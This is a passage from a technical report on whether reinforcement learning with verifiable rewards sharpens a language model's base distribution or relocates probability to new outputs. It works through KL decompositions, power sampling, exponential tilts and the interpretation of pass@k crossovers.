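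Restricting α to 1 or more and taking the closest member of the family solves this problem. The derivative of KL(π || π_α) with respect to α is H(π, π0) − H(π_α, π0). If the policy's cross-entropy is above the base's entropy, this derivative is positive for every α ≥ 1, so the closest permitted member is the base itself. The sharpening part is then zero and the whole divergence is remainder. When α* is 1 or more, the closest permitted member is the one at α*. In both cases, the remainder is the policy's divergence from the nearest sharpened copy of the base, with the base itself included as the α = 1 copy.

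The result depends on what counts as one output. Suppose that in Karan and Du's example the first token is the final answer and the second affects only the wording. Sharpening the distribution over whole texts with α = 2 raises answer a from 44% to 56%, so that it overtakes b, which was more common under the base model. A researcher who counted only answers would find a positive surprisal shift and a sharpening part of zero, even though the policy was made exactly by sharpening the base model's distribution over texts.

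α* is also hard to estimate for long texts, because when samples from the base are weighted by π0(y)^(α−1), one sample can again get nearly all the weight. A related estimate fails this way in Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, where the terms of an average over sampled continuations differ by hundreds of nats. Estimation is easier in chess, where a position usually allows only a few dozen moves, and a study of chess models fits α to a trained policy directly.

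### Four uses of the word

Researchers use "sharpening" in at least four senses, and a policy can be sharpened in one sense but not in another. Karan and Du use it to mean reweighting that favours outputs with high likelihood under the base model, and the power distribution is the natural example. Their meaning is close to the strict sense above.

Other researchers infer sharpening from success rates. They look for a rise in pass@1, the average probability that a single sample is correct, with no rise in pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. This test depends on which answers are correct and not directly on which were likely under the base model. If D is the correct answer, raising its probability from 5% to 45% greatly improves pass@1, but pass@100 can barely rise because it was already 99.4%. The change looks like sharpening under this test, even though it raises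 the probability of the base model's least likely answer.

Huang and colleagues' *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2025) gives a third definition, which Tomihari and Sato restate. The model rates its own outputs by log-probability. A policy is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts, it gives the top-rated output, or the tied top-rated outputs together, a probability of at least 1 − δ. In the four-answer example, π_4 gives A a probability of 0.879, which meets the threshold on this prompt for δ = 0.2 but not for δ = 0.1. The definition doesn't restrict how the policy divides the remaining probability.

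In its loosest sense, sharpening means any shift of probability among outputs the base model already produced. Talwar and colleagues, for example, describe the sharpening view of RLVR as concentration on reasoning paths the base model already produces. A softmax network gives every possible text some probability, so this definition excludes nothing unless the researcher also sets a minimum for how often the base model must have produced an output. The policy that raised D would count as sharpened with a threshold of 1% but not with one of 10%.

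Evidence that RLVR sharpens in the second or fourth sense therefore does not show that it acts like a change of temperature. Researchers have tested that narrower claim more directly.

### Reproducing reinforcement learning without training

Tomihari and Sato show that tempering is the optimal result of reinforcement learning when the reward is the output's log-probability under the base model and the objective subtracts β times the KL divergence from the base. The optimal policy is then π_α with α = 1 + 1/β, so β = 1/3 gives α = 4. Under the hypothesis that RLVR is tempering, a verifier's reward has much the same effect as this log-probability reward.

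The two rewards agree only where correct outputs tend to be likely. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derive how the success rate ρ on one prompt changes with α:

dρ/dα = ρ(1 − ρ) × (average log-probability of correct outputs − average log-probability of wrong outputs)

Both averages are over the outputs of π_α and use the base model's log-probabilities. In the four-answer example, raising α to 4 increases the success rate from 50% to 88% if A is correct, but lowers it from 30% to 11% if B is correct. RLVR, by contrast, rewards B when B is correct.

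Xiao and colleagues tried five values of the exponent α, from 1 to 16, on 20 mathematics questions and found that the best value varied by question. Using α = 4 throughout gave an average success rate 0.17 lower than using the best value for each question. Some of this gap is probably chance, since the highest of five noisy estimates tends to be too high. Still, if training sharpened the model's distribution by a different amount for each prompt, a test that applied one α to all prompts would wrongly count that variation as remainder.

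Karan and Du asked whether sampling from the base's power distribution could match a model trained with GRPO. They couldn't sample from π_α directly, because Z_α is a sum over every possible text. Instead they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which requires only the ratio between two texts' probabilities. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens and then tries 10 times to revise the text so far. Each time, it picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version. The acceptance probability depends on the ratio of the two versions' base probabilities, raised to the power α, with a correction for how likely the program was to propose each version. The program doesn't use a verifier. With enough attempts, the accepted texts would follow π_α.

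They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The GRPO model had been trained on problems from the same source. Tomihari and Sato later repeated the first three measurements with their own code.

| Method | Karan and Du | Tomihari and Sato |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.496 | 0.508 |
| Low token temperature | 0.690 | 0.683 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 0.748 | 0.714 |
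| GRPO | 0.785 | not tested |

Power sampling, which requires no training, achieved 87% of the gain from GRPO. Lowering the token temperature, which takes almost no extra computation, achieved 67%. In a repeat of the experiment, power sampling's advantage over low temperature was about half as large. On HumanEval, a test of programming problems, power sampling scored 0.573 and the GRPO model scored 0.537, but the GRPO model had trained only on mathematics.

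Power sampling also beat GRPO on a third model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, by 0.508 to 0.406 on MATH500. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because GRPO had little effect for sampling to reproduce. The base model already scored 0.400, so GRPO had hardly improved it on the type of problem it trained on.

Karan and Du also compared likelihoods, because two methods can have similar accuracy but produce different outputs. They plotted a histogram of the average log-probability per token that the base model assigned to each method's MATH500 answers. Power sampling's answers were more likely than the base model's own but still varied, while the GRPO model's answers were concentrated at the most likely end. This is good evidence that training favoured texts that were already probable under the base model. Length is unlikely to change this conclusion, since GRPO's answers were only slightly longer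 than the base model's, at 671 tokens against 600.

The histogram can't show how much of the change was tempering. It gives an approximate cross-entropy, but calculating the part of the change that wasn't tempering also requires the trained policy's own entropy. A GRPO model that gave one likely text per question could have the same average likelihood as a sharpened copy of the base model that gave many. The per-token average could also hide a few rare but decisive tokens.

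MATH500 is a favourable test for the hypothesis because likelihood and correctness correlate well on it. When Tomihari and Sato sampled four answers from the base model and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token, accuracy rose from 0.508 to 0.680. They also applied power sampling to a network with random weights, which raised the likelihood of its outputs but left its accuracy at zero.

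### Whether the samplers reach the power distribution

Talwar and colleagues doubt that power sampling samples from π_α. They ran Karan and Du's algorithm for 400 steps and found that, at higher α, it accepted almost only revisions that raised the text's likelihood, and then got stuck. One reason is that rewriting a block changes the log-probability by tens of nats, which nearly determines whether the algorithm accepts the revision, whatever the value of α.

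Another obstacle, Zhou and colleagues explain, is that a mathematical argument may depend on a method chosen in its first few lines, and a random cut rarely falls early enough to change it. If the choice comes within the first 20 of 1,000 tokens, only 2% of cuts can change it, so the algorithm mostly rewrites details of the argument it already has.

A newer sampler, Power-SMC, generates many texts in parallel and periodically copies the ones with the largest weights. When Talwar and colleagues started it with 64 texts, the final texts had only six distinct beginnings among them. The likelihood of its outputs hardly changed as α rose from 1.5 to 4, although it should have increased under the true power distribution.

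They then tried a cruder method that isn't designed to follow π_α. It generates 16 texts at a low token temperature, and after every 64 tokens it keeps the four most likely and copies them. On MATH500 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, it scored 70.0%, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone. Most of Power-SMC's advantage therefore seems to come from picking likely texts, rather than from giving each text the probability that π_α assigns. Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They changed Karan and Du's algorithm to cut the text where the model's uncertainty jumps, so that it would revise important choices more often. The modified algorithm beat best-of-n sampling in most of their comparisons at a similar token budget.

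To test whether the power distribution is a good target in itself, Talwar and colleagues trained models towards it by minimizing KL(π || π_α) and raising α in stages to 4. This worked well for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reached 78.4% on MATH500, compared with 75.4% for low-temperature sampling. Phi-3.5-mini gained only two points over low-temperature sampling and did worse than with Power-SMC. The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into producing very short outputs, so they reported no score for it.

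The collapse occurs because the power distribution gives more weight to short texts. Karan and Du's power sampling, by contrast, produced answers averaging 679 tokens, slightly longer than the base's, which is consistent with the sampling stopping well short of its target. Their result is still informative about RLVR, because it shows that selecting texts to which the base assigns high probability can recover most of GRPO's gain on these problems. It is much weaker evidence that GRPO moves a model along the power family. Talwar and colleagues can't settle that question either, since they didn't compare their results with a model trained by RLVR.

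### Comparing tempering with a task reward

The closest comparison comes from *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026), which used the same reinforcement learning method for both objectives. One set of runs trained the model towards π_α without rewarding correct answers, and another rewarded correct answers without a KL penalty. In every run, π0 was already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table gives pass@1 in percent, first for an early-stopped version and then for the end of training. The results are for a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH500 and a 4-billion-parameter model on the harder 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

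| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 29.5 |
| Towards π_α, α = 1.25 | 62.4, then 61.7 | 34.0, then 35.2 |
| Towards π_α, α = 2 | 63.1, then 61.3 | 34.6, then 22.2 |
| Towards π_α, α = 4 | 63.4, then 19.8 | 23.0, then 23.0 |
| Reward for correct answers | 66.8, then 66.9 | 43.4, then 40.9 |

On the easier problems, tempering with early stopping gained about 60% as much as the task reward. On the AIME, it gained less than half as much at best, and strong tempering made the model worse. The AIME has only 30 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the task reward also did best on the two other hard tests.

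Mittal and colleagues checked whether poor optimization had caused the collapse. In runs that used the base model's log-likelihood as the reward, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so the training was succeeding at its objective. They then scored every text at a fixed length, which removed the advantage of stopping early. The 3-billion-parameter model trained towards π_4 now finished at 61.2% on MATH500 instead of 19.8%. Length therefore explains most of the collapse, but tempering still scored below training on the task reward with this correction.

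Power sampling without training scored 27.6% on the AIME, below the untrained model, but this comparison is unreliable. With α = 1 the sampler should reproduce the model's ordinary outputs, but it scored 22.4% instead of 29.5%, which suggests that the sampling procedure itself lowered accuracy.

A final set of runs combined the two objectives. The ideal policy for the combined objective is proportional to π0(y)^α × exp(r(y)/β), where r is the reward for a correct answer and a smaller β gives the reward more influence. With a strong reward (β = 0.0001), extra sharpening brought no clear benefit. The final AIME scores were 45.3% for α = 1, 44.2% for 1.25, 44.4% for 2 and 40.1% for 4.

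These results count against the claim that RLVR is equivalent to tempering, especially on problems the base model usually gets wrong. They don't establish that the task reward moved probability onto rare outputs, because a reward for correct answers can also raise moderately likely correct texts above likelier wrong ones. Tempering can't do this, since raising probabilities to a power preserves their order. Mittal and colleagues didn't report the probabilities the base model assigned to the trained models' outputs, so their scores aren't enough to tell whether training reordered fairly likely texts or relocated probability to rare ones.

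## Relocation to correct, rare or reworded outputs

"Relocation" could describe probability moving to correct outputs, to outputs the base model rarely gave, or to rewordings of the base model's usual outputs. So far, this report has used it only in the second sense. When a model's success rate on a problem rises from 20% to 90%, probability has moved from wrong outputs to correct ones, but the rise doesn't show whether the base model rarely gave those correct outputs. Even if the trained model's outputs are rare under the base model, they may differ from its usual outputs only in wording.

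Sorting the outputs into groups helps to separate the movements. An output's probability is the probability of its group times its probability within the group, so its log ratio is the sum of a log ratio for the group and a log ratio within it. Averaging over the trained policy's outputs gives

KL(π || π0) = KL between the group probabilities + Σ_g π(g) KL(π(· | g) || π0(· | g))

where π(g) is the policy's total probability on group g and π(· | g) is its distribution over the outputs in that group. This holds for any grouping.

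### From wrong outputs to correct ones

With two groups, correct and wrong, the identity becomes the correctness split:

KL(π || π0) = KL(ρ || ρ0) + ρ KL(π⁺ || π0⁺) + (1 − ρ) KL(π⁻ || π0⁻)

Here π⁺ is the policy's distribution over correct outputs alone, rescaled to add up to 1, and π⁻ is the same for wrong outputs. KL(ρ || ρ0) compares the two success rates as if they were the biases of two coins:

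KL(ρ || ρ0) = ρ ln(ρ/ρ0) + (1 − ρ) ln[(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ0)]

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the split for the opposite direction, KL(π0 || π), where the weights are ρ0 and 1 − ρ0. The choice of direction matters most on hard problems. If the success rate rises from 0.1% to 90%, a rearrangement among the correct outputs has a weight of 0.001 in KL(π0 || π) and 0.9 in KL(π || π0).

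The two within-group terms cannot be negative, so KL(ρ || ρ0) is the smallest divergence possible for a policy with success rate ρ. A policy achieves it by multiplying every correct output's probability by ρ/ρ0 and every wrong output's by (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ0), which leaves the distribution within each group unchanged. For example, if only D is correct, the four-answer policy that raised D and scaled down the rest has the smallest divergence of any policy with a 45% success rate.

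Raising the success rate from 0.2 to 0.9 costs at least

0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.354 − 0.208 = 1.15 nats

For a starting success rate of 0.001, the same calculation gives 6.122 − 0.230 = 5.89 nats. If a policy's success rate went from 0.2 to 0.9 and its measured divergence is 5 nats, the other 3.85 nats come from moving probability among correct outputs or among wrong ones, which doesn't affect the success rate.

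The split has to be calculated for each prompt and then averaged. Two problems with base success rates of 0.1% and 39.9% have an average of 20%, but raising both to 90% requires an average divergence of at least 3.2 nats per problem. Putting the 20% average into the formula gives only 1.15 nats, and a researcher who did this would mistake the other 2 nats for rearrangement.

### The conditioned base and the exponential tilt

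Among policies that are always correct, the one with the smallest divergence from the base model is the base model conditioned on being correct. This is OpenAI's case of drawing until a sample lands in a chosen set, here the correct outputs, so its divergence from the base is −ln ρ0, where ρ0 is the base success rate. That is 1.61 nats at a success rate of 0.2 and 6.91 at 0.001. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) propose this distribution as the ideal target for training, because it removes the wrong outputs and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged.

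Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a closely related optimum. Suppose training maximizes ρ − β KL(π || π0), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is then

π_β(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is 1 for correct outputs and 0 for wrong ones, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is called an exponential tilt. Unlike the power family, it multiplies all correct outputs by the same factor, however likely each one was. The odds of success, ρ/(1 − ρ), are the base model's odds multiplied by e^(1/β).

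Kruszewski and colleagues show that as β approaches zero, the success rate approaches 1 and the tilt approaches the conditioned base. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the divergence of the conditioned base from the tilt goes to zero, but the divergence in the opposite direction is infinite for every positive β, because the tilt still gives wrong outputs some probability. If β is exactly zero, a policy that always repeats one correct output scores as well as the conditioned base.

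The same penalty has very different effects on easy and hard problems. A β of 0.28 raises a success rate of 20% to 90%, but raises one of 0.1% only to 3.5%. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) shows that when pass@k is rewarded instead of single-sample success, the optimal policy is still an exponential tilt, but with a different effective β for each prompt. For k = 8 and the same β of 0.28, solving the paper's equation gives success rates of about 39% for the easier problem and 21% for the harder one. The inner distributions stay the same, so even this objective gives no reason to favour some correct outputs over others.

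An example from Dymetman illustrates that real training may not reach these optima. The base model gives five outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three outputs are correct. The table splits the divergence of two policies from the base model, in nats.

| Policy | Success rate | KL(ρ ‖ ρ0) | Within groups | Total KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps nearly the old proportions among correct outputs | 0.93 | 0.440 | 0.001 | 0.441 |
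| Gives one correct output 88% of the time | 0.98 | 0.595 | 0.628 | 1.223 |

When β is below about 0.064, the concentrated policy scores higher on the objective because its success rate is 5 points higher, which outweighs the penalty for its extra divergence. The conditioned base would score higher than both, with a success rate of 1 and a divergence of 0.693. But a network may be unable to represent the conditioned base, while it can easily learn to repeat one output.

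Dymetman tested this with three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens. A sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched. The policy chose each token based only on the one before it, so it couldn't in general coordinate the first and last tokens. With β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and with β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. Collapse also occurred at small β when the policy could represent the conditioned base, so limited capacity is not the only cause.

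Sampling noise may also shift probability between correct outputs. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove that an ideal update with 0/1 rewards multiplies the probabilities of all outputs with the same reward by the same factor, even if the penalty is measured from the current policy instead of the base. They then consider a model trained repeatedly on its own samples, with a reward of 1 for every output. The updates average to zero, but random variation between batches still lowers the expected entropy, under a condition on how entropy varies along each update. Rewarding every output with −1 has the same effect. A large divergence within the correct outputs is therefore not evidence that the reward favoured the outputs that gained probability.

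### From common outputs to rare ones

A softmax network gives every possible output some probability, so an output can be "new" only in the sense that the base model was unlikely to produce it within a stated number of samples. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines access to a solution this way. If the probability of a correct output is s, the chance of getting at least one in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, which is about 63% when s = 1/n and n is large.

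A sampling budget therefore corresponds to a level of surprisal. An output with probability 1/n has a surprisal of ln n, so a budget of 8,192 samples sets a threshold of 9.0 nats. The threshold is approximate, and an output's absence from the samples doesn't prove that its surprisal is above it. Wu and colleagues calculate that 8,192 samples without a success rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates above about 1 in 2,700.

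This definition doesn't work for individual long texts, because even a typical long text from the base model is so improbable that it would count as rare at any practical budget. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by adding up the probabilities of all correct texts for a question. A researcher could do the same for all texts that share an answer or a method.

Moving probability to correct outputs can also move it to rare ones. The policy that raises a success rate from 0.001 to 0.9 with the least divergence from the base model multiplies every correct answer's probability by 900, so an answer the base model gave once in 100,000 samples now appears about once in 111. If the success rate starts at 0.2, the factor is only 4.5. In both cases the correct outputs keep the same proportions relative to one another, so relocation to rare outputs doesn't require favoring some correct outputs over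 others.

Relocation can leave the average surprisal unchanged. Suppose the four-answer base model also gives a fifth answer, E, once in a million samples, which hardly affects the other probabilities. Training then produces a policy that gives A 96.6% of the time and E 3.4% of the time. The move towards A, which has a surprisal of only 0.69 nats, lowers the average, but E's surprisal is 13.8 nats, so even its small share is enough to cancel the drop.

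| Surprisal under the base | Answers | Base model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 nat | A | 50% | 96.6% |
| 1 to 3 nats | B, C, D | 50% | 0% |
| Above 9 nats | E | 0.0001% | 3.4% |

The surprisal shift is zero, yet E has become about 34,000 times as likely. Splitting the divergence into sharpening and remainder doesn't help much either. The policy's cross-entropy equals the base's entropy, so the entire divergence of 0.99 nats counts as remainder, even though the policy nearly always gives the base's most likely answer.

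The remedy is to compare the full distributions of surprisal, as the table does, and report the share of outputs beyond the chosen budget. With a budget of 8,192 samples, that share rises from one in a million to one in 29. The sample from the trained policy must be large enough to include the rare outputs, since a batch of 20 would contain no E about half the time.

The total divergence also limits how much probability can relocate. If the base gives a set of outputs probability ε and the policy gives it probability m, the grouping identity implies that the total is at least KL(m || ε), the same formula as for success rates. With a total of 0.1 nats, a set that the base produces once in a million samples can have gained at most about 1.2% of the probability. A small divergence therefore still allows a little probability to move onto very rare outputs, but rules out a large shift.

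### From one wording to another

Outputs can also be grouped by meaning, with paraphrases in the same group. The identity then separates the divergence between the two models' distributions over meanings from the average divergence in wording within each meaning.

Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 40%. Whichever answer it gives, it starts 95% of its responses with "We" and 5% with "Okay". Training raises its accuracy to 70% and makes every response start with "Okay", but changes nothing else.

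| | Surprisal shift | Entropy drop | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | −0.041 | 0.062 | 0.022 |
| Opening word | 2.797 | 0.199 | 2.996 |
| Whole text | 2.757 | 0.261 | 3.017 |

More than 99% of the divergence comes from differences in wording. The answers have become slightly more typical of the base model, although the strongly positive surprisal shift for whole texts suggests a move to rare outputs.

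Wu and colleagues' measurements show that in real models, too, texts can become more varied while answers become less varied. They sampled 32 outputs per question on five mathematics benchmarks and estimated the entropy of the final answers from their frequencies. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, an RLVR method that builds on GRPO, this entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61, while the average entropy per token rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Its responses also became about three and a half times as long, so the entropy of whole texts probably rose considerably. These figures are affected by the restricted sampling settings, and they don't give the split itself, which requires divergences instead of entropies.

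The split between meaning and wording depends on how texts are grouped, which is a matter of judgement. If every text has its own group, the whole divergence counts as meaning, and if all texts share one group, it all counts as wording. The result can also vary between less extreme groupings. Suppose a base model always gets the right answer, using algebra 90% of the time and geometry 10% of the time, and training makes it always use geometry. The divergence is 2.30 nats, all of which counts as wording if texts are grouped by final answer but as meaning if they are grouped by method.

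Deciding which outputs are correct involves the same kind of judgement. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that if a reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. Suppose 15% of a base model's outputs reach the correct answer by sound reasoning and 5% reach it by flawed reasoning, and training raises both figures to 45%. The total divergence is 1.28 nats however correctness is defined. Movement from wrong to correct accounts for 1.15 nats of this if only the answer matters, but only 0.25 if the reasoning must also be sound. In the second case, the rest is rearrangement among outputs that count as wrong.

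Verifier errors matter most where correct outputs are rare. If 0.1% of the base model's outputs are correct, and the verifier accepts all of those and 1% of the wrong ones, then about 91% of the accepted outputs are wrong. Conditioning the base model on acceptance would give a policy with that same error rate and a perfect training score.

A split is meaningful only together with its grouping, but the objection doesn't make the result arbitrary. Grouping can only hide differences, so a large divergence between coarse groups, such as final answers, will also appear in any finer version of the grouping. A small divergence is weaker evidence because coarse groups may hide a change of method. Researchers can address this by choosing the groupings before looking at the trained policy's outputs and reporting results for more than one.

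### Which question each split answers

The splits can seem to conflict in how they describe the same change. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer 10% of the time and each of 90 different wrong answers 1% of the time. Training raises the correct answer to 90% and scales the wrong ones down equally, without changing the wording of any answer. The divergence is 1.76 nats.

| Method | Question it answers | Result in this example |
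|---|---|---|
| Surprisal shift and entropy drop | Have the outputs become more typical of the base, and less varied? | Yes to both: the shift is −1.84 and the drop is 3.60 |
| Sharpening and remainder | How much of the change could come from raising the base's probabilities to one power? | All of it, with α = 2.91 |
| Correctness split | How much of the change is movement between wrong and correct outputs? | All of it |
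| Distribution of surprisals, with a budget | How much probability moved onto outputs the base rarely gave? | None: the rarer answers lost probability |
| Split by meaning | How much of the change is in content and not wording? | All of it |

The model used to be wrong 90% of the time and is now right 90% of the time, yet its outputs have become more typical of the base. This is possible because the correct answer was already the base's most common one, while the wrong answers were individually rare. For any policy that leaves both inner distributions unchanged,

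surprisal shift = (ρ − ρ0) × (average surprisal of correct outputs − average surprisal of wrong outputs)

where both averages are over the base model's own outputs. When the success rate rises, the shift is negative whenever the base's correct outputs are less surprising on average than its wrong ones.

If the base model had instead given a single wrong answer 90% of the time, the same rise in success rate would also have produced a divergence of 1.76 nats, all of it due to probability moving from the wrong answer to the correct one. But the surprisal shift would have been +1.76 nats, and the entropy drop and the sharpening part would both have been zero.

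## What pass@k can show about the two patterns

Most of the splits require both models' probabilities, but a researcher can measure success rates with only samples and a verifier. Much of the evidence on RLVR therefore comes from pass@k, the probability of at least one correct output in k samples. For a problem with success rate ρ,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

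Researchers have to estimate pass@k from n samples, of which c are correct. Putting c/n into the formula in place of ρ gives a result that is too low on average when k is above 1. The standard alternative considers every way of choosing k of the n samples and takes the share of choices that include at least one correct sample:

estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With one correct sample in 10, half of the possible choices of five include it, so the estimate for k = 5 is 0.5. The simpler method gives 0.41. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, notes that no other unbiased estimator has a smaller variance.

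### How two curves cross

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. Training raises the success rate on the first from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowers it on the second from 0.02 to zero.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@7 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Trained model | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The trained model leads until k = 6, and then the base model overtakes it. With many samples, both models almost always solve the first problem, so only the second distinguishes their scores. Yue and colleagues reported such crossovers in 2025, and much of the debate about RLVR is about how to interpret them.

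The drop in the second problem's success rate makes the curves cross but hardly affects the KL divergence. By the formula for success rates, that drop requires a divergence of at least 0.02 nats, while the change on the first problem requires at least 0.79. Raising the second problem's success rate to 0.9 would have required at least 3.2 nats.

### What k samples can detect

To have a 95% chance of at least one success in k samples, the base model needs a success rate ρ0 of about 3/k, or about 0.003 for k = 1,024. A policy that always solves such a problem has diverged from its base by at least −ln ρ0, which is 5.8 nats in this case. 1,024 samples are therefore enough to trace relocation back to the base only up to about 5.8 nats. The limit is 3.8 nats for k = 128 and 7.2 nats for k = 4,096.

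A base model that fails on all k samples may still be able to solve the problem. Yang compares two problems, one that the model solves in 1 of 1,000 samples on average and one that it solves in 1 of 100,000. With 256 samples, the model will usually fail to solve either. With 4,096, it will solve the first at least once 98% of the time and the second only 4% of the time. Extrapolating a pass@k curve far beyond the number of samples is therefore unreliable. When Yang used 256 samples per problem to predict the difference between two models at k = 4,096, the uncertainty intervals were about ten times as wide as the differences later measured.

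### What success rates leave out

Pass@k depends only on a model's success rates. It can therefore give information about KL(ρ || ρ0), the first term of the correctness split, but not about how probability moved among the correct outputs or among the wrong ones. It also gives no information about entropy, the likelihood the base model assigns to the trained model's outputs, or how a model reaches an answer.

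In the example, the trained model might now always answer the second problem with the base's most common wrong answer, as strong tempering would, or with a wrong answer that the base gave once in 10,000 samples. The pass@k curves would be identical in both cases. Tempering can also occur without a crossover. If the correct answer is the base's most common one on every problem, sharpening the distribution over answers raises every success rate, and the trained model has the higher pass@k at every k. A crossover therefore shows that the trained model has lost coverage of some problems, but it doesn't show that training acted like a lower temperature.

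The average also hides gains that are smaller than the losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some problems the base had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable, while a larger number that the base could solve stopped being solvable. A fall in pass@256 therefore doesn't rule out relocation onto correct answers that the base rarely gave.

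### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

A correct answer counts towards pass@k even if the model guessed it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly would have a pass@1,024 of 64%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects that pass@k ignores how reliably a model solves each problem. It proposes Cover@τ, which counts only problems the model solves with a reliability of at least τ. In the two-problem example, the base model covers both problems at τ = 0.01 but neither at τ = 0.5, while the trained model covers one problem at both thresholds.

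In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude lucky answers by grading the reasoning. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, counts an output only if the final answer is correct and so is the chain of thought, the reasoning written before the answer. They compared the Qwen2.5-32B base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version, for k up to 1,024.

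The base model caught up with the trained model and even overtook it on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-pass@k at every k on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The lead was especially large on the 2025 exam, which came out after the base model's training cutoff. The benefit was less apparent on MATH500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, where the base model could already find sound solutions within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

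In one example, a geometry problem about a rhombus, the base model wrongly assumed the rhombus was a square and put its centre in the wrong place, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

The grader was an 8-billion-parameter language model that checked each chain of thought three times. Wen and colleagues reported separate results for chains that passed at least one check, at least two, and all three. Repeated checks help if the grader's errors are independent, but it may accept the same flaw every time. Even a few such errors greatly inflate the score at large k. If a model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning 1% of the time, and the grader accepts 5% of those outputs, the model's CoT-pass@1,024 is 40% even if it never reasons correctly.

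Wrongly rejecting the base model's sound solutions could exaggerate the trained model's lead, but the errors would have to be severe. On hard problems, rejecting half of those solutions would lower the base model's score at k = 1,024 only to about what it should have been at k = 512.

Wen and colleagues checked difficult cases by hand, but checking selected cases doesn't give the grader's overall error rate. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, warn that when a model grades a test, small changes to the test, such as reordering the options, can change scores by as much as the reported gains. They prefer to verify answers with programs where possible, and add that written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. The CoT-pass@k results are good evidence that lucky answers inflate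 the base's score on the AIME, but weaker evidence of the size of the remaining gap.

In a training run of their own, Wen and colleagues found that a growing share of the outputs with correct answers also had sound reasoning. They prove that if sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does, GRPO gives sound outputs a positive average advantage, even though the reward depends only on the answer. This explains why sound outputs become more common overall, but not why their share of the correct outputs grows, because the exponential tilt multiplies the probability of every output with a correct answer by the same factor. Ordinary pass@k can't detect this rearrangement within the correct outputs.

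### How response limits change the result

Evaluators limit response length, and a verifier marks a response wrong if it reaches the limit without an answer. Base models often write longer or more rambling responses than their RLVR-trained versions, so the limit tends to cut off base models' responses more often.

Yang tested the effect on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a reasoning model trained with RLVR, using 1,000 mathematics problems. DeepScaleR's base model is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so π0 here was already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The table gives DeepScaleR's pass@k minus the base model's at k = 1 and at the largest k measured.

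| Token limit | Base outputs cut off | DeepScaleR outputs cut off | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at largest k | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 30.6% | 12.2% | +0.191 | +0.005 (k = 64) | None |
| 16k | 15.5% | 1.9% | +0.083 | −0.011 (k = 256) | Visible from k = 27, but not statistically supported |
| 32k | 5.6% | 0.4% | +0.076 | −0.015 (k = 64) | Visible from k = 15, and statistically supported |

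More than half of DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 disappeared when a longer limit gave the base enough tokens to finish. The short limit had also hidden the crossover. On programming problems, a limit of 2k tokens instead favored the base. It cut off 50% of the base's outputs but 61% to 82% of those from two RLVR models, and both scored below the base at every k up to 64. With 8k tokens, both beat the base at k = 1 and neither showed a statistically supported loss at larger k.

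### Whether a crossover is more than noise

Two pass@k curves can cross by chance, particularly on a benchmark as small as the AIME. Estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so an unlucky batch can shift a long stretch of the curve. Separate error bars at each k can't establish that the true difference between the curves changes sign.

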